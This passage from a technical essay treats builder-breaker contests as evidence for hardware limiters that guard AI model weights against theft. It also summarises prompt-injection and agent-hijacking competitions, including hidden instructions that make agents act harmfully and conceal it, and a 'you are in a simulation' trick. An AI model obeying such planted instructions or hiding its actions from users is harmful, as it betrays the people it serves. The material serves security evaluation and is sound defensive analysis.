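Planting ten flaws gives only a rough estimate. If breakers find six of them, the true detection rate could be from about 26% to 88%, and the number of unplanted flaws still hidden could be from none to about eight. If breakers found 30 out of 50, the number still hidden would be between one and four. A simple limiter hardly has room for 50 believable flaws, but the organisers could plant a few in each of several devices and combine the results.

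The estimate also fails if the planted flaws are easier to find than the real ones. The Maryland breakers exploited nearly every simple mistake but missed more of the conceptual flaws, so an organiser who planted only simple mistakes would overrate the breakers. For a limiter, the planted set should include design errors, such as a clock that the servers can adjust or a recovery mode that does not enforce the cap, as well as an occasional wrong number in the code.

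Breakers may also find planted flaws by examining only what has changed in a design. HACK@DAC starts from public designs, so a team can compare the altered version with the original. The organisers' own additions make this harder, since most of the changes are harmless. To prevent such comparisons in a limiter contest, each team should receive only one version of each device. An independent engineer would plant the flaws, and the builder would lose no points for them.

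HACK@DAC publishes the full list of flaws after each event, and software companies and researchers use the designs to test new tools. A published list is useless for measuring later breakers, particularly AI models that may have trained on it. Organisers who want to compare breakers from one year to the next would have to keep some planted flaws secret and remove them from any device that goes on sale.

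### The four contests compared

| | Chip layouts | DARPA | RP2350 | HACK@DAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Six encryption circuits, never manufactured | Four experimental processor designs | A chip already on sale | Open-source chip designs with planted flaws |
| Breakers' access | Complete layout files | Remote, with source code for at least two designs | Physical, with as many chips as they bought | Complete design files |
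| People | 23 builders, 3 breakers | Over 580 breakers | Nearly anyone could enter; four winning entries | Several hundred since 2018 |
| Effort | 3,240 hours building, 1,080 breaking | Over 13,000 hours | Nearly five months; total hours unknown | Two months, then a 48-hour final |
| Reward | A ranking for builders | Cash for each successful attack | $20,000 for each winner | A ranking and a chance to present |
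| Result | Every Trojan fitted every final layout, usually with errors at first | Ten flaws, none in Morpheus | Four winning attacks, and one by hired testers | No published detection rates |
| Afterwards | Organisers released all the materials | Three fixes during the contest; test platform released | Revised chip fixed four of five flaws | Designs and flaw lists published |

Breakers' success is most clearly connected with how much time they had, and a two-week event would have missed most of the following results. Nobody broke the RP2350 in the first month, but four entries had succeeded by the end of the fifth. Muench called his attack a "multi-month project" with many dead ends. DARPA's successful entrant was still finding flaws in the last week, and the layout breakers roughly doubled their success rate in the eight months after the contest.

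The effect of prize money is harder to judge. Raspberry Pi doubled its prize and extended its deadline at the same time, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. The second challenge offered the same $20,000 for much longer and had produced no winner by the time the organisers weakened the target. At $100 an hour, $20,000 pays for five weeks of full-time work, and entrants can't be certain of winning it. A reader of the company's blog thought the prize was too small to attract people with the necessary skills. The winners of the first challenge evidently had other motives. Muench said he had "plenty of fun", and IOActive is a security company that planned to develop its technique further.

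Physical access allowed attacks that remote breakers could not have tried, and all the RP2350 breaks depended on it. But it was not always necessary, since DARPA's breakers found ten flaws without touching a chip. It also did not guarantee a break in Raspberry Pi's second challenge, where breakers could make any physical measurements they liked.

Documentation probably also mattered, but no contest tested its effect fairly. The layout breakers and HACK@DAC contestants had complete designs, and the RP2350 has a detailed public data sheet. The best evidence is the DARPA entrant's account, in which nearly every finding began with reading source code. Sanctum and CHERI may have been at least as secure as Morpheus but easier to study.

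Raspberry Pi's experience also suggests that hired testers and public contests find different weaknesses. The company had worked with two well-known specialists before the launch, and it later commissioned Hextree's evaluation. The public still found four attacks in parts of the chip that these professionals had been free to examine.

### Lessons for a limiter

DARPA's breakers could write their own programs for their attacks, because a processor has to run whatever program its user gives it. An egress limiter counts bytes and decides whether to pass them on, so it never has to run an attacker's program and can do without most of the software in which DARPA's entrant found flaws. The rate of one flaw per 1,300 hours therefore can't be used to predict how many flaws a limiter would have.

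The location of the flaws is a better guide. Four of the five RP2350 attacks targeted the moments when the chip starts, restarts or changes mode. A limiter has such moments too. When the power comes on, it must load its cap from somewhere, and it may pass traffic for a second or two before it starts counting. A 72-hour run without interruptions would not test these moments, and someone who controls the servers might be able to cut power to the whole rack. An official run should therefore include restarts, power cuts and software updates.

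Interactions between layers caused problems in DARPA's processors, and they can do the same for a limiter. The limiter may correctly count the traffic it receives while the switch beside it sends some traffic by another route. Breakers should therefore attack the complete installation, with the same switches, management links and settings that the customer will use.

Physical attacks carry over less directly. An RP2350 breaker needed to disturb the chip successfully only once, because the secret was 16 bytes long. If a laser pulse makes a limiter skip one check, only one extra packet gets out, and a thief would need about 670 million packets of 1,500 bytes to move 1 TB. The attack becomes serious only if a single pulse can change something that lasts, such as the stored cap. Builders could guard against this by storing several copies of the cap and comparing them constantly. A break rule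 that counts delivered data already treats both a single skipped check and a lasting change correctly.

The device also has to keep working after the attack. IOActive and Ledger could ruin a chip to read its secret, but a thief who ruins a limiter has probably also cut the connection. This is a smaller obstacle for a data centre's owner with spare units and plenty of time.

The layout contest applies to the limiter's own chip, which a dishonest factory could alter like any other. Knechtel and colleagues note that finished chips are harder to inspect for Trojans when they are made with more advanced processes. A limiter that passes 100 kB per second doesn't need a 7-nanometre chip, so its builder could choose an older process with larger features and have an independent laboratory examine samples.

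Freezing the attack in that contest made the ranking fair to builders, but it rewarded the design that better attacks weakened most. The organisers of a limiter contest could rank the devices under fixed conditions and then give breakers several more months with the leading two or three. The sponsor should wait for the results before ordering in bulk. Raspberry Pi needed about six months to produce a corrected one-dollar chip, and it couldn't correct the ones that customers already had.

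## How much a broken or unbroken safeguard shows

If a builder claims that no attack in scope can get more than 100 kB per second past a limiter, one valid break refutes the claim. A failed attack rules out only that attack, so when every attack in a contest fails, how strongly the result supports the claim depends on how likely the breakers were to succeed if the device had a flaw.

Let f be the sponsor's estimate, before the contest, of the chance that a limiter has a flaw serious enough for a break. Let d be the chance that the breakers would find such a flaw if it existed. If the limiter survives, the chance that it has a flaw falls to

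f × (1 − d) / (1 − f × d)

Suppose f is 50% and the competition reports the safeguard as unbroken. With strong breakers, say d = 90%, the chance falls to 9%. With weak breakers, say d = 10%, it falls only to 47%, and the sponsor has learned almost nothing.

A break refutes the claim for the attacked device, but the same approach may work in a better-built device, unless one attack defeats several designs. After the builder repairs the flaw, earlier failed attacks are weaker evidence that the device is secure, because the repair may have introduced a new flaw.

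### Schneier's case against cracking contests

In the 1990s, companies offered up to $1 million to anyone who could break their firewalls or encryption, and treated the lack of a winner as proof of security. Schneier (1998), in *Crypto-Gram*, called contests "a terrible way to demonstrate security", arguing that the rules were unfair, the analysis was uncontrolled and the incentives were poor.

The rules were unfair because contestants often got less information than a real attacker would have. The designers of the FEAL encryption algorithm published an encrypted file and offered a prize for recovering the text. Nobody won, yet cryptographers have repeatedly broken FEAL by other methods. A limiter contest can mostly avoid this problem by giving breakers the source code and control of the servers. The contest's fixed definition of a break is harder to defend. Schneier's own contest, on the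 Twofish cipher, offered $10,000 for the best criticism of any kind. A limiter contest can come closer to this by paying for small leaks and well-argued written reports.

Schneier also asked whether ten people who each worked 100 hours did 1,000 hours of analysis or all tried the same things. Organisers who pay fees and require logs can at least find out who worked, for how long and on what. They can recruit teams with different backgrounds, but they can't guarantee that the teams will think of different attacks.

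Schneier calculated that, at $125 an hour, a $10,000 prize paid for two weeks of work, which was not enough time even to read the code. A breaker might also get nothing because a rival was faster or the company refused to pay. Guaranteed fees and an independent judge solve these problems if the sponsor can afford them.

*Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), a mailing-list reply, added that a successful breaker may keep the flaw secret and use it once the product is on sale. This is the hardest objection to answer. Few people could profit from a secret flaw in a prototype limiter, but a state that expects to be subject to a control on AI chips could gain far more from one than any prize would pay, and it has no reason to enter.

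Schneier concluded that a system's trustworthiness comes from the amount of analysis it has received, whether or not there was a contest. That is a fair standard for a builder-breaker competition, which is a way to buy and record analysis. The calculations below are attempts to measure how much analysis the sponsor got.

### What 60 failed attempts rule out

If each of n attempts has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest p that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is

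p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 attempts this is 4.9%. A good approximation is 3/n, or 5%, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask first how thoroughly the trial looked for side effects. The equivalent questions for a limiter are whether the rig could detect a break and whether the breakers were skilled.

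The 5% is an upper bound on the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and the true chance may be zero. If the true chance is 5%, the chance of at least one success in another 100 attempts is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. To show with the same confidence that 100 further attempts have less than a 5% chance of producing a break, organisers would need about 5,800 attempts with no breaks. At 72 hours per attempt, six test rigs would need about eight years to run them all.

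Contests on AI software can reach that number quickly. In February 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI agent an email address and a secret file, told it in 15 lines of instructions not to reveal the secret, and invited the public to trick it. In three days he counted 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders and no leak (Irarrázaval, 2026, *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*). According to Willison (2026), 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts by June, still without a leak. By the rule of three, the chance of success per attempt was at most 0.05%.

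That figure is too optimistic because many of the 6,000 attempts tested very little. Irarrázaval reports that most attacks were single messages with no follow-up, and that one person sent 20 variations in four minutes. After a few hundred attacks, the agent began to skip suspicious-looking emails and noted in its memory that the volume suggested an organised security exercise. Willison found the result encouraging but advised against using such an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

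#### When attempts overlap

Attempts by people with the same tools aren't independent. If eight teams make 60 runs, and each team mostly repeats one idea, it may be fairer to count eight attempts. The upper bound then rises from 5% to 31%. If all eight teams use the same AI agent, the right count may be closer to one.

Published tests of AI models show how far real attempts can depart from independence. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for one, ten and 100 attempts to trick that model with hidden instructions. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives rates from a similar test of newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

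| Model | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | Measured chance of at least one success | Chance if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |

This is probably because some tasks are easy to attack and others are very hard, so further attempts mostly fail on the same hard tasks. The 99.4% figure therefore probably overstates the danger to an unbroken limiter from 100 more attempts of the same kind. But the 60 failures are poor evidence about a new kind of attack, such as one that uses equipment none of the teams owned.

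Organisers can estimate how often a new kind of attack would turn up. *STADS* (2018) adapts a method from ecology, where researchers estimate the number of unseen species from those they have seen only once. Applied to a contest, the chance that the next attempt uses a new method is roughly

number of methods seen exactly once / number of attempts

If 12 of the 60 runs used a method that no other run used, the figure is 20%. At 20%, the breakers were still coming up with new ideas when time ran out, and the sponsor should consider extending the contest. If the figure is near zero, these breakers have probably run out of ideas, though a different group might not have.

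### Time to break

Some contests report how long devices lasted. For an unbroken device, the organisers know only that it would have lasted longer than the contest, and statisticians call such data "censored". The reported average will be too low if it leaves these devices out, because it then covers only the weaker ones, or if it counts them as broken on the last day.

Survival analysis uses censored data correctly. Take a 42-day contest with six limiters. Breakers defeat three of them, on days 5, 12 and 20. A fourth fails on day 15 because of a faulty power supply, and two are unbroken at the end. At each break, the organisers multiply the running estimate by the share of devices under attack at that moment that survived:

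| Day | Devices under attack | What happens | Estimated share that last beyond this day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | One break | 5/6 = 83% |
| 12 | 5 | One break | 83% × 4/5 = 67% |
| 15 | 4 | One withdrawn | 67% |
| 20 | 3 | One break | 67% × 2/3 = 44% |
| 42 | 2 | Contest ends | 44% |

The three broken devices lasted 12 days on average, but the method estimates that 44% of such devices would last at least six weeks. With only six devices, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 79%.

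The method assumes that a device's removal from the contest has nothing to do with its strength. This is true if a device is removed because its power supply fails, but not if breakers give up on the hardest device after a week. Nobody attacks that device in the remaining five weeks, so those weeks provide no evidence about its strength. Organisers should therefore measure time in hours of attack instead of calendar days.

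The measured time to break a safeguard can depend heavily on when the clock starts. HackerOne and Hack The Box ran a ten-day contest in September 2025 with 11 challenges, most of which involved getting data out of AI systems. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that the median time to a first success was 13.6 hours from the start of the contest, but only 19 minutes from when a team first opened a challenge. Both medians cover only the 217 entrants who solved at least one challenge, and any of the other 287 registrants who tried and failed are missing from the data. On the final challenge, 74 teams succeeded and 96 tried without success, so an average over the 74 would make it look easier than it was.

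Shared tools and blind spots distort survival times as well. If one new tool defeats three limiters in an afternoon, the table will list three breaks that came from one discovery. If no team has the equipment to measure electromagnetic emissions, every device that leaks through them will look durable until some team gets it. Extending the curve beyond the deadline is also risky, because breakers learn, as they did in the RP2350 contest.

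When every target is eventually broken, the time each one took to break is still a better measure than whether it was broken. The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this time in expert hours. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, getting past one model's safeguards against biological misuse took 40 times as long as it had for a model released six months earlier, though AISI's experts found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

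### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

When breakers find flaws, the overlap between different teams' findings gives a rough idea of how many flaws are left. The method comes from wildlife biology, where researchers catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many of the next catch are marked. Geer, a security researcher, explains in *The Undiscovered* (2015) how it might apply to software.

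Suppose Team A finds 12 flaws in a limiter, Team B finds 10, and six are the same. Team A found six of Team B's ten, so it seems to find about 60% of the flaws. If its 12 flaws are 60% of the total, the total is 20. In general, where m is the number that both teams found,

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

The two teams found 16 different flaws between them, so about four remain. Geer recommends a corrected formula that suits small numbers better:

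N = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

This gives about 19 flaws, of which about three remain. A standard calculation puts the total between 16 and about 25, so anywhere from none to about nine could remain.

The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Shared tools violate both assumptions. If four of the six common flaws came from a scanner that both teams ran, any team using it would have found them, so they are little evidence of the teams' own thoroughness. Without those four, Team A found eight flaws, Team B found six, and two were the same, for an estimated total of 8 × 6 / 2, or 24. Adding back the scanner's four gives 28, which leaves an estimated 12 flaws unfound instead of four. This estimate is little more than a guess, though, because it relies on only two common flaws. Geer describes a similar remedy from earlier research,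 sorting flaws into groups of equal difficulty and estimating each group separately.

Contest rules can bias the result in the opposite direction. If teams have to share the points for a flaw, each has a reason to look where its rivals won't. Their findings then overlap less, and the formula overestimates how many flaws remain.

The estimate leaves out flaws that neither team could have found. Geer also points out that the most skilled finders keep quiet. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) notes that the estimate applies only to a fixed version of the code. A builder who rewrites the limiter's software every month may add flaws faster than anybody can count them.

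In *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, Spring (2023) doubts that such counts make sense. Spring argues that the supply of undiscovered flaws in modern software is effectively unlimited, partly because no general procedure can determine what every possible program will do. If so, an estimate that about four flaws remain can cover only the kind of flaw these teams were able to find. This objection is serious for a large operating system but weaker for a limiter that does one simple job, because engineers may be able to prove a particular small program correct even though no method works for all programs.

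### What a quarter of a million attempts measured

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse a public contest on "agent hijacking". In this attack, someone hides instructions in an email, file or web page, and an AI agent that reads them carries out a harmful action. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and that at least one attempt succeeded against every model.

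*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of the contest. The security company Gray Swan ran it for three weeks in late 2025 with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take the harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

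The number of attempts is not a good measure of how severe the test was. The 50 most active people made about 88% of the attempts, or roughly 4,800 each, compared with about 80 each for everyone else. The organisers removed exact duplicates, but an attack with one changed word counted as new. In 63 nearly identical successful attacks, the attacker told the agent that it was inside a simulation. These attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

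A bigger total also doesn't mean stronger attackers or weaker targets. An earlier contest on AI agents drew 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 breaks, according to Gray Swan (2025). It had almost seven times as many attempts as the later contest, but about the same success rate, 3.4% compared with 3.2%. The two contests used different models and tasks, so we can't tell from the totals which set of models was more secure.

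Even the success rate depends on whether one counts attempts or scenarios. Attackers succeeded in only 0.5% of their attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, yet they found at least one successful attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, or 35%. The 35% matters more to a company that uses the model for one of those 13 tasks. The contest also gave attackers an unusually good view of the agent's conversation and switched off the extra filters that some companies use, so the rates don't predict how often real attacks would succeed.

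#### Transfer tests

In an open contest, each model faces different attacks from different people. To compare the models more fairly, Dziemian and colleagues ran each of 2,679 successful attacks against every model that could process it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been by far the weakest model in the contest, but in this test 45% of the attacks succeeded against it, compared with 53% for Qwen3 VL and 51% for Nova 1 Premier. Claude Opus 4.5 was still the strongest, at 2.5%.

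Attacks that had beaten strong models usually worked on weaker ones, but rarely the other way round. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

Organisers of a limiter contest should try every successful attack on all the other limiters, to distinguish one builder's mistake from a weakness in the whole approach. However, if the other entries were poor, a limiter's resistance to the attacks that broke them is little evidence that it is strong.

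Repeating an attack on its original target is also worthwhile. In the hijacking contest, repeated attacks often failed, although at least half of those on the Claude and GPT models worked a second time. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that judging each attack only once makes the results less reliable. A limiter should behave more predictably than a language model, but attacks that depend on precise timing may work only occasionally, so judges should record how many tries each attack took.

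Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the company was also running a three-week bounty with large prizes for attacks on agents configured as they would be in real products. Regular rounds make sense because the results quickly go out of date. Schneier reports that by July 2026, attackers who had 15 attempts at Claude Opus 5 succeeded only 2.0% of the time.

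### Comparing a contest with a state attacker

The rule of three also applies to hours of attack. If breakers spend T hours on a device without a break, the highest break rate compatible with that record is about 3/T per hour. Eight teams of four working full-time for six weeks put in 7,680 hours, so if they find no break, the true rate could still be as high as about one break per 2,560 hours.

An operation in RAND's second-highest class, OC4, has 100 people for a year, or around 200,000 hours. At one break per 2,560 hours, it would average about 78 breaks. To show with 95% confidence that such an operation had less than a 5% chance of success, a contest would need nearly 12 million hours of attack without a break. At $100 an hour, this would cost about $1.2 billion, more than the budget RAND assigns to a single operation in its highest class.

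This calculation wrongly treats all hours as equal. A hundred people duplicate some of each other's work, while a state can bring tools, stolen documents and access to suppliers that no contestant has. AI agents are also making attack hours much cheaper for both. But the gap is too wide for any plausible adjustment to close. The hijacking contest's $40,000 would pay for 400 hours at the same rate, less than one hour per participant. A sponsor worried about states needs evidence that doesn't depend on counting failed attacks.

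### Proof, certification and expert review

Engineers might prove mathematically that a limiter's software keeps to its token-bucket bound whatever data it receives. Spring notes that this is easier if they write the program and the proof together. The proof would hold only under its assumptions, for example that the clock is accurate, the processor works as described and data has no other way out. Spring also warns that a program can meet its specification and still do the wrong thing because the specification was wrong.

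Laboratory certification puts every product through the same published tests, so a buyer can compare two enclosures certified years apart, whereas two contests with different breakers are hard to compare. Testers also check routine matters that contestants may find too dull, such as how a device handles its keys. But a standard changes slowly, and a laboratory that follows one has limited reason to invent new attacks.

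Expert reviewers can report a weakness without exploiting it, so they could have listed the visible flaws that breakers in the Maryland software contests left unexploited. Reviewers can also question the claim itself, for instance by pointing out that the cap is too high for the buyer's model. But they may dismiss an attack as impractical when someone with the right equipment could make it work. The RP2350's makers underestimated laser attacks in this way and learned of their mistake from a contest.

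Doing the review first makes sense for a limiter that protects valuable weights, because the design is still easy to change then. The contest and a proof of the counting software could follow, with certification last, once the design has stopped changing. A contest held before the review would probably pay out much of its prize money for mistakes that two or three experts could have found in a week.

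### A checklist for reading a contest report

Suppose a manufacturer announces that its egress limiter is "unbroken after 60 attacks by eight expert teams". A regulator or laboratory could check the full report like this:

| What to check | What the manufacturer's report states | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The exact claim | No more than 100 kB per second, plus 5%, over 72 hours | A 1 TB model would take 116 days to leave, or about a week if the thief compresses it sixteenfold |
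| Breakers' access | Control of the servers and the source code; no opening the device and no management ports | No evidence about the data centre's owner, or about theft through a management port |
| Whether the rig could detect a break, and the device could do its job | Judges detected a deliberate leak of 10 kB per second; the limiter passed the service test with the same settings | The failed attacks were real failures against a usable device |
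| Hours of attack | 4,200, of which three teams did 80% | Compatible with one break per 1,400 hours |
| Variety of attacks | 45 of the 60 runs used the same AI agent; judges counted nine different methods | The upper bound per attempt is nearer 28% than 5% |
| Planted flaws | Breakers found five of eight | They find perhaps 63% of such flaws, but the true rate could be from 24% to 91% |
| Partial results | Two leaks of a few bytes per second | Harmless at that speed, but the builder should explain why nobody could make them faster |
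| Judges and records | The manufacturer's staff judged; no logs published | An outsider can't check whether they rejected a valid break |
| Tested version | The product on sale has newer software | The result doesn't cover the changes |

A reader who thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance of a serious flaw within the scope, and who trusts the 63% detection rate, would now put the chance at about 27%. That is a real improvement, but a criminal group of ten people working for six months would put in about 10,000 hours and, at one break per 1,400 hours, would almost certainly succeed.

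A laboratory could reasonably install this limiter as one of several defences against intruders who take over its servers, if it blocks the management ports and lowers the cap to allow for compression. A regulator should not accept the limiter as a control on a data centre whose owner might cheat, because the breakers never opened the device. Before relying on it, both should ask the manufacturer to release the logs to an independent judge and to repeat the attacks on the current software. The new attacks should cover the management ports and involve at least two teams that use different tools.
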